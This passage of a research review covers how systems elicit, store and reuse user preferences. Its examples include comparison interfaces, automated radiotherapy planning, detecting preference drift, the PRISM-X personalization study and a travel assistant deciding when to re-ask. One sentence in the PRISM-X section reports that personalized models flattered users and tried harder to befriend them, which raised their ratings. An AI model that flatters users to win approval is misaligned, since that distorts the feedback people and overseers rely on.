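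Fifteen pairwise answers carry at most 15 bits of information, while ranking ten offers in nine steps can carry almost 22. Yet people found about equally good jobs with each method, so the extra information didn't help them much within a minute. They liked ranking best, although they found it slightly more work. When two traffic experts in Amsterdam used the program to choose signal settings, they chose the same setting by ranking but different ones by pairwise comparison.

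Longer lists had some advantage in other experiments. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues had 360 people guide a program that summarized articles or adjusted the colours of photos. Each round took longer with a list than with a pair, but the time per item was about the same, and the researchers recommend lists. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the ten experts found comparing groups more efficient than comparing pairs, but it took more mental effort. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people found it slightly but consistently harder to mark their preference between two robot movements on a slider than to choose one or answer "about equal".

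The best available figure for open questions comes from simulations by Kobalczyk and colleagues, in which one written message could be more informative than 8 to 16 comparisons. At 15 comparisons a minute, those would take between half a minute and a minute, about as long as writing a short message. Open questions and comparisons may therefore be about equally informative per minute, though real users probably write less informative messages than the simulated users did.

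None of these experiments measured how much a navigation session reveals per minute. The rate is probably low, since a single choice among five plans carries at most 2.3 bits of information and the sessions in Málaga took about 14 to 16 minutes. But the user spends that time making a decision they need to make anyway, so the assistant gets the information without asking for extra effort.

### Sliders set on one patient and used for others

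*Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reuses an operator's choices. The operator sets the sliders for one prostate cancer patient, and the program stores the setting and applies it to new patients without further steering.

For each new patient, the program keeps moving the dose targets slightly beyond what it has already achieved and adjusts the weights so that the balance between objectives stays close to the one the operator chose. It doesn't copy the first patient's doses, which may be impossible or needlessly high for someone with a different anatomy. In one test, the researchers chose two settings on the same patient, one sparing the rectum more than the other. The mean rectum dose differed between the two settings by 7.4 gray in that patient and by an average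 of 8.7 gray in nine others, so the chosen tradeoff carried over fairly well.

In the main study, two outside hospitals each supplied 10 patients for setting up the program and 20 for testing it. The developers at Velindre Cancer Centre in Cardiff moved the sliders themselves, guided by each hospital's earlier plans and by discussions with its staff. An oncologist and a dosimetrist at each hospital then compared the automatic plans with the ones the patients had received, without knowing which was which. The table gives the oncologists' verdicts.

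| Automatic plan compared with the original | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 18 | 13 |
| Equivalent | 0 | 6 |
| Worse | 2 | 1 |
| Average change in mean rectum dose | −3.7 gray | −1.8 gray |

Lowering the rectum dose meant that the high-dose region followed the shape of the target less closely. This tradeoff matched the preferences the hospitals had expressed during setup. At hospital A, the volume of bladder receiving low and intermediate doses also rose slightly, but not by a clinically relevant amount.

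The 31 wins come partly from reusing a tradeoff and partly from the program optimizing more consistently than people planning by hand, and the study can't separate the two effects. The researchers also didn't compare the automatic plans with plans steered individually for each patient. They acknowledge that a single setting assumes the best balance is the same for everyone, and recommend testing this. For patients with unusual anatomy, they expect an operator may have to use the sliders again and average the resulting weights.

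The tradeoff also depended on who was choosing. Velindre prioritized sparing the rectum more than either outside hospital did. The two outside hospitals were more alike, so the developers started with hospital A's settings for hospital B and made only two important changes. After seeing the results, hospital A changed its manual planning to spare the rectum more. Its earlier manual plans had not matched its own clinical preferences, so a program trained only on those plans could have learned the wrong tradeoff.

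A traveller's bookings vary more than prostate treatments under one protocol, so the comparison holds for a monthly business trip on the same route but not for a family holiday. Another option is to automate the search without reusing earlier cases. The system in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* works through each patient's tradeoffs this way, and it worked consistently across several community clinics.

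### Noticing that preferences have changed

In *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) tested ways to detect a change of mind during a search. Simulated decision makers ranked five solutions in each of nine rounds. Their rankings at first depended on only two of the 4, 10 or 20 objectives, and their priorities shifted by varying amounts in the third round.

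After each round, the program estimates which objectives the latest ranking follows. If any of them isn't among the objectives it is currently optimizing, it flags a change in the person's preferences. Shavarani and colleagues compared three ways of treating older rankings. Discarding them only after detecting a change gave the best final solutions, followed by always keeping them. Always discarding them gave the worst results, even after a large shift in preferences.

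This test can miss a change that matters to a traveller. Someone who still cares about cost and time, but now values an hour at €100 instead of last year's €50, has no new objective. To catch that change, an assistant would have to notice that recent choices no longer fit the stored range.

The program also drops objectives that don't seem to matter. This cut the number of objective values it had to calculate by more than 60% after the first round. By the fourth round, it had found both relevant objectives and was still optimizing about two others. But an objective can seem irrelevant only because all the solutions shown have the same value on it. If every trip on the list is direct, the user's choice can't reveal a dislike of changing trains. To reduce this problem, Shavarani and colleagues added small random variations to the values, which helped on some test problems and made little difference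 on others. An assistant could instead record that the user's view on changing trains is still unknown.

Later work has done more to make preference models readable than to detect change. On artificial test problems, Quadt and colleagues' tree found the most preferred solution more reliably than two existing methods, though the rest of its final solutions were slightly worse on average. Because the whole model is one tree, a user could read it and point out that the seven-hour limit applied only to last month's appointment. ParetoChat relies on the user to raise such points, because it doesn't systematically look for criteria missing from its list.

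### Stored preferences after two years

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with AI users. In 2023, 1,500 people described how they wanted AI models to behave and rated many answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard small Llama model. The second was trained further on everyone's ratings, and the third's training also took account of each person's own ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with a stored description of the person in its prompt.

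| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Average rating compared with the standard model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Stored description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from knowing what people in general like, and knowing the individual added only about 1.5 points. Models given the stored descriptions did worse than models given no personal information, largely because their answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting probably works better with more advanced models.

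People's stated preferences had hardly changed, although they now used AI far more. When shown what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence for reuse than it seems, because people may readily agree with their own words, and nearly half edited the text when given the chance. A general statement can also stay true while the person's preferred tradeoff changes. Someone may want "clear and thorough" answers in both years but accept far fewer words in the second.

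The experiment also shows that a single choice is a noisy measure of preference. Even within one session, a person's highest-rated model was also their first-ranked one only 69% of the time. Behaviour was a poorer guide. The model people wrote to first, or wrote the most to, matched their stated favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. An assistant that learned from clicks and message lengths would be learning mostly noise. A drawback of the personalized training was that both trained models flattered people more and tried harder to befriend them, and people gave higher ratings in response.

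Simulating users is a poor substitute for such a test. When GPT-4o played each participant, it identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32% of the time after having conversations of its own.

### A research assistant that keeps a profile

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested MyScholarQA, a system that writes reports on scientific literature and both stores users' preferences and asks about them. It infers a profile of each user from papers the user selects. For each question, it then proposes actions that would tailor the report, such as adding a section on a certain method. Users can edit the profile, and they approve or change the actions before the system starts.

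In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, proposed actions and resulting passages. They complained that some statements applied to the whole person what was true of only a few papers. An assistant might make the same mistake by concluding from one choice of D that a user generally prefers speed. Of the actions users disliked, about 44% were too narrow and 24% strayed from the question. Language models acting as judges predicted these reactions no better than a program that always gave the most common answer.

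In tests with artificial profiles, personalized actions also conflicted with the user's question more often than generic ones did. With one model, 18% of the personalized actions conflicted with the question, compared with 8% of the generic ones.

Users didn't want to explain themselves every time. One wanted the system to "know about me once then act accordingly". But after using MyScholarQA, many asked for more control, including a way to emphasize certain actions and a switch to turn the proposals off. Similarly, people in the PRISM-X study gave personalization an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 when it relied on preferences or ratings they had given deliberately, but only 53 when a system inferred their preferences from things like chat history or demographics.

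### When to reuse, confirm or ask again

A stored range is most useful when every plausible price in it leads to the same plan. For the user who chose D from all five plans, the earlier table gives a 0.3% probability that an hour is worth only €10. If a faster trip next month saves one hour for €25 more, booking it would be a mistake only in that case. The mistake would cost the user €15, so the expected loss is about 5 cents. If the faster trip costs €50 more, the expected loss rises to about €2.50, mostly because an hour may be worth only €30. The assistant can book the first trip without asking, but a quick question is worthwhile before booking the second.

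This calculation assumes the new trip is like the old one. Who is paying, why the user is travelling and how hard it is to cancel can matter more than the stored price.

| What the assistant does | When |
|---|---|
| Reuses the tradeoff and says so | The trip is of the same kind, all plausible prices lead to the same plan, and the user can easily undo the booking |
| Confirms it with a concrete offer | Plausible prices lead to different plans, or the record is old or rests on a single choice |
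| Asks afresh | The purpose is new, a new objective matters, recent choices don't fit the record, or a mistake would be costly and permanent |

To check whether an earlier choice still applies, the assistant could remind the user that they paid €120 to save three hours last time, and ask whether saving one hour is worth €50 today. This question is easier to answer than one about an abstract price per hour, and it lets the user mention relevant differences, such as that the company paid last time.

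One objection is that any stored tradeoff can turn a single choice into a permanent rule. Suppose the assistant records that an hour is worth at least €40 to the user, then hides every slower trip that saves less than €40 per extra hour. Every trip the user picks after that will fit the record. After a year, the assistant seems to have a dozen confirmations, but the user never had a chance to contradict it. Balepur and colleagues raise a related worry that personalization could keep researchers away from new ideas.

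The formula for noisy choices avoids this trap if the assistant includes only the plans it showed. When it offers a single trip and the user accepts, the chance of that choice is 100% at every price, so the probabilities stay the same. The assistant also has to give the user a chance to disagree, for example by occasionally showing a slower, cheaper trip that it would otherwise rule out based on the record.

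The assistant can also let old evidence fade. Shavarani and colleagues mention an earlier program that gives outdated answers less weight. If the assistant moves its probabilities 10% of the way back to their starting values each month, the 68% it gave to €60 an hour falls to 37% after a year without new evidence. By then the record is too weak to settle a close decision, and the assistant has to ask again. People with stable preferences will sometimes have to confirm preferences the assistant had already recorded, but one concrete question a year seems a small burden, provided that users can also read, correct and delete the record.
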